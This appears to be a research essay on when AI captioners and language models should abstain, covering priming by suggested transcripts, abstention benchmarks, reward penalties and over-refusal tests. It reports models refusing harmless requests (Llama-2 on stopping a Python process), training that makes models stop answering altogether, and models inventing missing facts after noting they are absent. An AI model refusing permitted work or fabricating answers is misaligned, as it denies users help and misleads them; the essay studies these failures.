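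Horvitz (2007) describes this kind of weighing in software that shares a task with a person. The software compares the expected costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, and calculates when to pause to learn more from the user or its sensors. But asking only works when someone is there to answer, and viewers of a recorded video can't ask the speaker anything.

### Showing both readings

Printing both readings seems to avoid the choice, since a parent and a moderator could each apply their own threshold. But it only works if readers can see a harmful reading without giving it too much weight, and research on disputed recordings suggests this is difficult.

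In 1994 David Bain, a young man in New Zealand, phoned to report that he had found his parents and siblings murdered at home. A court convicted him of the murders the following year. When the police digitised the call for a retrial in 2009, an officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that the officer had misheard, though they disagreed about what the sounds were. The court had the four seconds cut from the recording and left them out of the transcript, and the jury found Bain not guilty.

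Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played an extract from the call to 50 students, most of them from a forensic linguistics course. When the students first listened, without any suggestion about the disputed seconds, none heard the officer's phrase, about a third heard "I can't breathe" and 38% heard no words. The researchers then suggested each phrase in turn, telling the students that some people heard it, and let them listen again as often as they liked. One group received the officer's phrase first, and the other received "I can't breathe" first.

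Among the students who received the officer's phrase first, about half accepted it, nearly all with some confidence. In the other group, 84% had just accepted "I can't breathe", but about half still accepted the officer's phrase when it came next, so having a more plausible alternative did not protect them. The suggestions also made people less willing to believe there was nothing to hear. The number who heard no words fell from 19 to 7 after the first suggestion and to 6 after the second.

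The officer's phrase may also have made the alternative harder to accept. Of the 25 students who received "I can't breathe" second, 17 accepted it, compared with 21 of the 25 who received it first. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A warning may not be enough to undo the effect. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (*Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, 2011) ran an earlier experiment with the same call and concluded that a caution from the judge was unlikely to overcome it. In Fraser's summary of the results (2011), which covers 190 participants, about 30% of those who received the incriminating phrase as a suggestion then heard it, and around half of these still heard it after learning that experts had rejected it. The other group first met the phrase when told that experts had rejected it, and 14% heard it anyway. People who heard the phrase were also more likely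 to consider the caller guilty, although they knew that the retrial had cleared him.

Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, provides another example besides the Bain call. It used a recording from a different murder trial, in which the court had admitted a police transcript. Earlier research had shown that the transcript was inaccurate but strongly influenced what listeners heard.

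None of these experiments tested a caption with two readings and a probability beside each. The students saw one suggestion at a time, and nobody told them how likely each phrase was. On the other hand, they were young, knew they were in a perception experiment, and had first listened without a suggestion. A police officer reading a transcript would usually have none of these advantages and might already suspect the speaker. Fraser and Kinoshita saw some sign that the incriminating phrase was more persistent in the 2011 experiment, where people heard the whole call and knew about the murders.

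If half of all readers believe the harmful reading whenever they see it, whatever probability the caption gives, showing both readings has half the expected cost of a false alarm plus half the expected cost of a miss. In the farming video, if "porn" has a probability of 0.1, showing both has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1, or 4.1, while printing "corn" has an expected cost of 0.1. At a probability of 0.9, printing either word or showing both has an expected cost of 0.9, so showing both has no advantage even where the choice between the words is hardest. Pietraszek's condition for costs that rise in proportion to the errors leads to the same conclusion, because abstention is then worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as each error.

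Readers who can check the evidence independently should do better. Someone who sees two translations of a written post can show the original to another speaker of the language. An indistinct recording is harder to check because a suggested reading changes what the checker hears. A transcript for police or courts could therefore mark a gap and show the software's suggestions only after the reader has listened and written down what they heard. For legal evidence, Fraser and Kinoshita want trained, accredited transcribers to produce the transcript from the start. They also question giving a jury two versions and trusting it to pick the better one.

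### Whether models abstain when they should

These options help only if the model abstains at the right times. The simplest approach would be to state the penalties for errors in the prompt and let the model decide. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on ten models without further training. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer carried a penalty that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points across tests. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

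On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models kept answering almost everything, however large the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either. Telling them to use that confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence, which raised every model's score. For penalties of 10 or more, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score a program would get for never answering. The models were so overconfident on these questions that they still gave too many wrong answers with the correct threshold.

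Sometimes none of the readings is right, as when a captioning system is choosing between "corn" and "porn" but the speaker said "horn". Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, created a similar situation by removing the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They instructed the models to abstain if no option was valid and deducted a point for a wrong choice. The models still chose a wrong option at rates from 9.9% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) to 52.2% (GPT-4.1-nano), with Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%. Ignorance explains only part of this, since GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong option 12.8% of the time on questions it had answered correctly every time before the correct option was removed.

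Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made little difference. This is weaker evidence that models are insensitive to penalties than Wang and colleagues provide, because the range was narrow and abstaining was right at every penalty. The wording of the instruction mattered more. When the prompt gave the penalties but did not mention that every option might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had previously solved every time. Adding that explicit instruction reduced the rate to 9.1%. A developer may therefore prevent more errors by telling a model "the speaker may have said neither word" than by increasing the stated penalty for an error.

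*AbstentionBench* (2025) covers a wider range of reasons to abstain, such as missing information and questions about events after a model's training. Models recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions in one of its 20 question sets and almost none in MediQ, a medical set. Larger models were no better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining, even though their answers became more accurate. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same effect when it compared seven reasoning models with versions without the reasoning training.

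More recent results show that some models note in their reasoning that information is missing but answer anyway. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested small open Qwen3 models on 744 items, some from AbstentionBench. Qwen3-8B answered 92% of the answerable items correctly but abstained on only 48% of the unanswerable ones. One unanswerable item is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call given only the rate after the sixteenth minute. A model typically writes in its reasoning that the earlier rate is missing, then makes one up and gives an exact price. Even when Qwen3-4B had explicitly noted that something was missing, it made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

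A two-sentence instruction in the prompt to answer if possible and otherwise abstain raised Qwen3-8B's abstentions on unanswerable items from 48% to 79%. Its accuracy on answerable items fell only from 92% to 90%. Further training can raise abstention more, although *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that models trained to abstain also declined many questions they could have answered. These tests involve missing facts more often than unclear speech, so the percentages may not carry over to captions. The results still suggest that developers should tell a model explicitly that a gap is an acceptable answer.

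### Letting a threshold decide

A developer can also apply the threshold in ordinary code instead of leaving the decision to the model. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested this on 47,837 IT help desk requests. The software either routed each request to one of eight categories or passed it to a person. A correct route carried no penalty, passing the request to a person carried a penalty of 1, and a wrong route carried a penalty of 5. If the probabilities are calibrated, the software should route a request only when the chosen category is at least 80% likely to be correct, because a 20% chance of a penalty of 5 equals the penalty for asking a person.

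The main test used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, trained on 33,486 labelled requests. When it routed every request, it got 15.3% wrong, at an average cost of 0.763. Gupta tried five thresholds on a separate set of requests, then applied the one with the lowest average cost to new requests. Wrong routes fell to 3.5% of all requests, and the average cost fell 38%, to 0.472. The software still routed 70.5% of the requests itself.

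Gupta chose a threshold of 0.6, well below the theoretical 0.8, because the software was underconfident. In the published figures, requests with a stated confidence between 0.6 and 0.8 went to the right place about 88% of the time, so a threshold of 0.8 would have sent too many of them to people. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, had shown that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

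Gupta's prompted language models did much worse. The best of eight combinations of model and prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a few examples, put 47.7% of 1,000 requests in the right category, compared with 87.9% for a small language model trained on the labelled requests. The comparison was uneven because the prompted models saw at most 24 examples and no definitions of the categories. After Gupta corrected their confidence scores and applied the 0.8 threshold, seven of the eight combinations passed every request to a person. The eighth, which used Haiku, routed 19 requests, all correctly.

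GPT-4o-mini's results show why correcting the scores was not enough. With examples in its prompt, it gave a confidence of 100% for every request but was right only 46% of the time. The correction changed every score to 48%, which made the average accurate but did not distinguish the requests it got right from those it got wrong. Because all the scores were still identical, a threshold could only accept or reject every request.

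A separate program trained to judge the answers can sometimes supply the missing information. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, such a program let a model answer 31% of trivia questions instead of 20%, while the error rate among its answers fell from 23% to 14.5%. But on a second set of questions, the same program scored worse than never answering.

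## Putting the costs into training

Gupta's threshold acted on the outputs of a finished model. A developer could instead put the error costs into training, so that the model learns to avoid the more harmful error. With image classifiers, this can give worse results than applying the costs afterwards. With language models it can work, but some models end up refusing to answer anything.

### Weighting a classifier's errors

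A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and a loss function scores its predictions during training. The usual loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category. Training adjusts the classifier to lower its average loss. To make some errors count for more, a developer can multiply the loss on certain examples by a weight w:

loss = −w × log p

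Suppose a false alarm is nine times as costly as a miss in the farming video. A false alarm can only occur when the speaker said "corn", so the developer gives those clips a weight of 9 and the "porn" clips a weight of 1. If the true probability of "porn" is q, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

output = q / (q + 9(1 − q))

A true probability of 0.55 gives an output of 0.12, and a true probability of 0.9 gives exactly 0.5. The weights have moved the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, so the classifier can pick whichever word has the higher output. Its outputs are no longer calibrated, but anyone who knows the weights can reverse the formula to recover the true probability.

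The developer could also train without cost weights and apply the same formula to the finished classifier's outputs. If the classifier learned equally well either way, the results would be the same. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none. The researchers trained a neural network to identify the disease and gave one disease 99 times the weight of everything else, as a hospital might if missing pneumonia were 99 times as bad as wrongly diagnosing it. They also trained the same kind of network without cost weights and adjusted its predictions afterwards.

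They repeated the comparison for three other chest conditions and for two collections of small photographs, where they gave the heavy weight to the category hardest to recognise. The table gives averages over five training runs. Lower is better for the weighted loss, and higher is better for the decision score, which gives more credit for correct answers in the heavily weighted category.

| Heavily weighted category | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Decision score, weights in training | Decision score, weights afterwards |
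|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Networks trained without the weights had a lower weighted loss in all six cases, by between 1% and 27%, even though the other networks had trained on that loss. In every case except lung infiltration, the worst of the five unweighted runs beat the best of the five weighted ones. The decisions changed much less, with the decision score rising by about 6% for pneumonia and staying the same for two of the conditions.

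When Autor and colleagues did not adjust the unweighted predictions for pneumonia after training, the weighted loss was higher than with weighted training. A developer who leaves the costs out of training therefore still has to apply them before the system makes a decision.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating how a classifier learns to tell images apart from how it uses what it has learned to choose a category. Weighting the loss corrects the choice, but it also changes how much the classifier can lower its loss by learning more.

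Suppose two X-rays have true pneumonia probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Without weights, the best outputs are 0.2 and 0.8, so a classifier that outputs 0.5 for both can lower its loss a good deal by learning to tell them apart. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the best outputs are 0.96 and 0.997. The classifier can then output a number close to 1 for both images with very little added loss, so learning the difference improves its loss much less.

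At very low probabilities, the effect reverses. For X-rays with true probabilities of 0.001 and 0.02, the best weighted outputs are 0.09 and 0.67, and the classifier gains more from learning the difference than it would without weights. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training could therefore be better in some settings.

With a cost ratio of 99 to 1, the hospital should act on any probability above 0.01, so a change from 0.001 to 0.02 affects the decision but a change from 0.2 to 0.8 does not. Weighting strengthens learning in the range that affects the decision. Their explanation therefore works only if what the network learns from the middle range also helps it near the threshold. That is plausible because the same network makes all the predictions, but the experiments compared finished networks and did not test it.

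The rarity of some diseases might instead explain part of the gap. Only about 190 of the training images showed pneumonia, and a network that puts heavy weight on so few images might fit their quirks. But rarity cannot explain all of it, because the gap was widest for cats, which made up a tenth of the images in their dataset.

### How far this applies to generative models

In pretraining, a language model learns from the same unweighted loss, applied to one token at a time. Weighting the loss on harmful tokens would distort the model's probabilities just as it distorts a classifier's. It is less clear whether this would also weaken learning. Autor and colleagues mention earlier work on pneumonia, with only two categories, that found a small effect. They suspect that the damage grows with task complexity, but they did not test this on text. Although the choice between "corn" and "porn" has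 two options, a captioning model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands.

Keeping the costs out of training is also more practical. A weight of 9 suits the farming video but would be badly wrong for the emergency call, where a miss was 99 times as costly as a false alarm. One unweighted model can serve both uses with different thresholds, while a weighted model needs retraining, or at least a correction, for each new cost ratio.

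The harm from an error in a caption or translation usually depends on the meaning of the whole sentence, so a developer often has no single category to weight. Adding the costs after training then means comparing whole candidate sentences by expected cost, as minimum Bayes risk decoding does. That requires good probabilities, and reinforcement learning tends to make a model's probabilities worse. This is one reason to consider putting the costs in the reinforcement learning reward, where most experiments on language models have put them.

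### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is better than abstaining when it is above zero, which gives

answer only if p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
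| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

This is the same two-choice threshold, except that a wrong answer loses λ points and an unnecessary abstention forgoes the 1 point the model could have earned. The top row is ordinary accuracy scoring, which never favours abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that it makes hallucinations persist by giving higher scores to models that guess.

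Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a real example in their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Of ten influential tests the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

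Test scores also affect training, because developers use them to choose data and methods. To reduce hallucination, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of the time answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This simple remedy lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When scoring deducted 1 point for each wrong answer, it raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

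### Stating the penalty and training with it

Stating the penalty in the prompt made little difference in the tests on expert questions described earlier. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) had already tried the same approach with eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model. The prompts offered "I don't know" as an answer and set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Another version mentioned no penalty.

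None of the eleven models abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions at any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. At a penalty of 25, a model that is wrong 6% of the time and never abstains scores 0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56 per question, while a model that never answers scores 0. The models almost never abstained on school arithmetic problems either. On very hard science questions, some models did abstain more when the penalty was higher. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100.

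The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 abstained more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. Without the remedy, all four still scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points.

Mohamadi and colleagues then used the penalty as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method they call reinforced hesitation. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, each with a different penalty, on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. The model had therefore learned something about which puzzles it was likely to get wrong.

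They also trained a somewhat larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard mathematics problems. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the score per 100 problems if each wrong answer loses 10 points.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 25 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 25 |
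| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowered the share of errors by about 2.5 points and the share of correct answers by 19 points, which is only worthwhile if an error does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

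Each row shows a separately trained model. The researchers also trained a single model on varying penalties and stated the penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. A company that captions both cartoons and emergency calls might therefore need a model for each.

### Tuning the reward for abstaining

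A developer can also leave the penalty alone and change the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining earns r, answering is better when p − (1 − p) > r, or

p > (1 + r) / 2

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". Before training, and without the "I don't know" option, Qwen-3-4B got 32.5% of the questions wrong and Granite-3.3-2B got 53.2%.

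| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At a reward of −0.5, abstaining is never better than guessing, because even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. Neither model abstained. At 0.3, Qwen's errors fell to less than a third of their original rate and its correct answers fell by about 20 percentage points, while Granite stopped answering altogether. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast at 0.3 is far too large to be chance.

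Training can also fail in the opposite direction. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model produces, and before training Granite abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training it on medical questions in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". With a reward of −0.5, it then abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Its wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, but its correct answers also fell, from 50% to 35%.

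*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the incentive to abstain for each question. During training, the model attempts each question eight times. If every answer it gives is wrong, the method encourages abstaining as strongly as it can, and if every answer is right, it discourages abstaining equally strongly. The break-even point remains 0.5, so this gives a clearer training signal without penalising errors more heavily. The resulting model abstained more accurately than one trained with a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same accuracy on answerable questions. The gain is modest and comes from a single training run.

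### How training can teach a model to stop answering

Like Granite, Mohamadi and colleagues' model stopped answering. It abstained on all the logic puzzles when the penalty was 20. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one point in training, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen even when the model could gain points by answering many of the questions. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model answer less often. The same parameters control its willingness to answer every question, so it also answers fewer of the questions it would get right. Because reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts, answering less also leaves it with fewer examples of answers that earn points.

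Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should pull the trained model back. Che and colleagues prove that this pull weakens at the same rate as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from below zero towards zero, so a developer who watches only that number will see steady improvement. In their experiments, models stopped answering questions they could still solve within ten training steps.

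This collapse can happen only if the model's average chance of being right is below the confidence needed to answer. Jha and colleagues' results fit this well. Granite was right 47% of the time before training. It kept answering when the required confidence was 37.5%, mostly stopped at 50% and stopped completely at 65%. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, just above the highest requirement, and never collapsed. Meeting the condition does not make collapse certain, as the recovery on the logic puzzles shows.

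The training method can also change the penalty without anyone noticing. A popular method has the model produce a group of outputs for each question, then rescales their rewards so that every group has the same average and spread. Suppose seven of eight outputs are abstentions and the eighth is a wrong answer. After rescaling, the wrong answer gets about −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 100, and a right answer in its place would get about +2.65. Once answers become this rare, training pushes the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever penalty the developer chose.

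Several researchers have tried to prevent collapse by making abstention less attractive. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, estimates how often the model should refuse and adjusts the reward for refusing during training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) penalises abstaining on answerable questions. Without that penalty, its model was best at refusing unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply.

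Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and states its confidence c, and the developer applies the threshold later. The reward includes a Brier score, which deducts (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average deduction is 0.21 if the model states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already trained models with a reward that combines correctness and a Brier score, and reported gains in accuracy and calibration.

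This resembles the lesson from the X-rays, which was to learn the probabilities first and add the costs later. But the evidence for language models is mixed. Che and colleagues found that training on confidence reports improved accuracy, calibration and the number of questions answered. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics, and their penalty-trained models scored higher whenever errors had a cost, especially a high one. Both groups used small models, and each group's results favoured its own method. I think the confidence report is the better starting point for software with many uses, because changing the cost ratio doesn't require a new model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims for similar flexibility by training one model to follow whatever confidence target it is given.

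### Penalising false alarms more than misses

These experiments penalised every wrong answer equally, and the models were answering questions or solving puzzles. None of the experiments trained a transcriber, translator or summariser on a reward that penalises false alarms more than misses. OpenAI's safe-completion training does consider how harmful a chatbot's response would be, but responding, unlike reporting, has no source for the output to match. These results can therefore only suggest how well a harm-weighted reward would work for reporting.

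For the farming video, such a reward could give 1 for a correct word, 0 for a gap, −1 for a miss and −17 for a false alarm. The cost ratio is still 9, because a false alarm is 18 points worse than the correct word and a miss is 2 points worse. These rewards give the same two thresholds as the earlier example with gaps, 0.5 and 0.94.

Now suppose the training set has 1,000 clips and the speaker says "porn" in 20 of them. Leaving gaps aside, here is how three models would score:

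| Model | "Porn" correctly printed | False alarms | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints "corn" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 960 |
| Uses the audio, less accurate | 16 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 902 |
| Uses the audio, more accurate | 16 of 20 | 1 of 980 | 974 |

A model that ignores the audio and always prints "corn" gets 96% of the maximum reward. The less accurate model scores lower, which is appropriate given these costs, because only 16 of the 21 times it prints "porn" are correct, and a cost ratio of 9 requires 90%. But a model usually has to pass through that level of accuracy to reach a higher one. If training penalises it for printing "porn" before it can recognise the word reliably, it may end up always printing "corn". The most it could then gain by improving is 14 points in 1,000 clips, which is a weak incentive to change.

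Che and colleagues' analysis suggests that the model could then get stuck. If all eight outputs for a clip are "corn", they all earn the same reward, and a method that compares outputs within the group learns nothing, even if the speaker said "porn". If just one of the eight is "porn", rescaling makes a false alarm and a correct detection count equally, so the cost ratio of 9 has no effect and training favours "porn" whenever it is more than 50% likely. The same reward could produce a model that never prints the harmful word or one that prints it too readily, and a developer can't tell which from the reward formula.

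### Testing for a model that always gives the benign reading

A paired test detects this failure, which average reward and overall accuracy miss because always printing "corn" is 98% accurate on the 1,000 clips. The tester records the same speaker saying a sentence twice, changing only the word in question, and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both recordings right. A model that always prints "corn", or always prints "porn", gets half the recordings right but none of the pairs, and a model that always leaves a gap gets no recordings right.

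The tester should start with clear recordings. The model should print the correct word for both recordings at this stage, whatever the cost ratio. The tester can then add noise in steps. As the word becomes harder to hear, a model with a cost ratio of 9 should begin to replace "porn" with "corn" or a gap well before it makes the opposite mistake. If it prints "corn" for "porn" while people can still hear the word easily, its benign bias is stronger than the costs justify.

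Some pairs should contain no offensive word, because a model may have learned to avoid a list of words without learning anything about which reading is harmful. Examples are "I was at home" and "I was not at home", or an Arabic greeting and a threat that resembles it. For the same reason, translation and summarization need pairs of source texts, where one contains a real threat and the other contains a harmless sentence in similar wording.

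The test also needs recordings that nobody can resolve, where a gap is the right output. These must appear alongside recordings that people can resolve, as *Abstain-R1* shows. A test of only unanswerable questions would have given the top score to the version of its model that refused far too many answerable ones.

Harmful readings make up half of a paired test but usually far less of real use, so the share of correct pairs does not show what the errors will cost. To estimate that, the developer needs separate rates for misses and false alarms. Suppose a model misses 20% of the harmful words and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the benign ones, and each miss costs 1 and each false alarm 9. If 2% of 1,000 doubtful clips contain the harmful word, the model's errors cost about 13 in total, compared with 20 for always printing "corn". If the company then uses the model on videos where 20% of such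 clips contain the harmful word, the model's errors cost about 47 per 1,000 clips, compared with 200 for always printing "corn".

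## Requests with one innocent and one harmful purpose

When someone asks a chatbot how to open a lock without a key, leaning benign can mean assuming the user is a locked-out tenant rather than a burglar, which leads to more help. It can also mean keeping the output harmless, which leads to more refusals, even for some locked-out tenants.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the company's first public rules for its models, included a rule against providing information hazards and a default of assuming that the user had the best intentions. Defaults had to be consistent with rules, so the rule took precedence when the two conflicted. That ordering doesn't settle how dangerous information must be to count as a hazard.

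### Working through one question

Thousands of people may ask a chatbot the same question, and it will give most of them much the same answer. It is therefore choosing a policy for the whole group. Four quantities matter:

- q is the share of askers with a harmful purpose.
- B is what an innocent asker gains from an answer.
- H is the harm done if a malicious asker succeeds.
- u is how much the answer raises that asker's chance of success. If the same instructions are easy to find online, u is close to zero.

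Refusing everyone costs (1 − q) × B per request on average, and answering everyone costs q × u × H. The model should refuse only if

q > B / (B + u × H)

This is the same threshold as before, with B as the loss from a false alarm and u × H as the loss from a miss. The table applies it to invented figures, with B set to 1.

| Question | q | u | H | Cost of answering | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
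| How to open a common lock, easy to find online | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.005 | 0.999 |
| How to open a lock, hard to find elsewhere | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.999 |
| The same, but the asker adds that the owner is away | 1 in 5 | 0.5 | 500 | 50 | 0.8 |
| A difficult step in growing a dangerous virus | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 billion | 10 | 1 |

The first question would be worth answering even if one asker in seven were a burglar, because burglars could easily look it up. Answering the virus question is the wrong policy, even though a model that assumed each asker was innocent would be right about 99,999 of every 100,000.

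The last row also depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If only one asker in 10 million were malicious, the expected loss from answering would be 0.1, and the model should answer.

A model can also give a partial answer. Suppose a general explanation of the virus question gives innocent askers 70% of the benefit of a full answer and malicious askers 1% of the help. The loss is then 0.3 in benefit plus 0.1 in expected harm, or 0.4 in total, which is less than the loss from refusing or answering in full. For the common lock, a similar explanation would lose about 0.3, so the full answer is still best.

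### How researchers measure over-refusal

Tests of over-refusal consist of requests that look harmful but aren't. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used tests. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. A language model wrote the OR-Bench prompts from a list of toxic words, and other models checked that they were harmless.

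One XSTest prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama-2, an older Meta model, refused on the grounds that it could not advise on harming any living being, "including a Python process".

The tester counts refusals, either by searching for typical refusal phrases or by using another language model as a judge. The share of safe prompts that a model refuses is its over-refusal rate, which is a false alarm rate. To measure misses, the tester also needs harmful prompts.

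Which of two models refuses more safe prompts can depend on the test. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran four tests on 21 models whose weights are public. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the safe prompts and Teuken-7B, a European model, refused 4.6%. On XSTest, Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% and Teuken-7B refused 11.1%.

False alarms also affect some groups more than others. On a test about hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

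### Whether safety requires over-refusal

If every model faced the same fixed trade-off, those that refused more safe prompts would comply with fewer harmful ones. OR-Bench's creators did find that safer models tended to over-refuse more, across 32 models. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship in their audit of May 2026, with a correlation of −0.032 on a scale from −1 to 1. They give the range of over-refusal rates as 0.26% to 40.7%, although their detailed results include a rate of 0.04% for Mistral-7B. Five models show how much the combinations varied on OR-Bench:

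| Model | Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Qwen was about as safe as Llama but refused harmless requests one-fourteenth as often. Airavata, a Hindi model, did badly on both safety and over-refusal. A high refusal rate is therefore neither necessary for safety nor enough to ensure it.

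The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the correlation in the detailed results is about −0.38, which suggests a trade-off but could be due to chance with so few models. The measure of harmful compliance is also unreliable. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.99 for over-refusal rates but only 0.36 for harmful compliance rates. This noise pulls any correlation toward zero.

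Even a perfectly measured correlation across models could not show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. Suppose each model gives every request a risk score and refuses those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes a model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. But a model with more accurate scores answers fewer harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones, and a comparison across models mixes differences in accuracy with differences in strictness.

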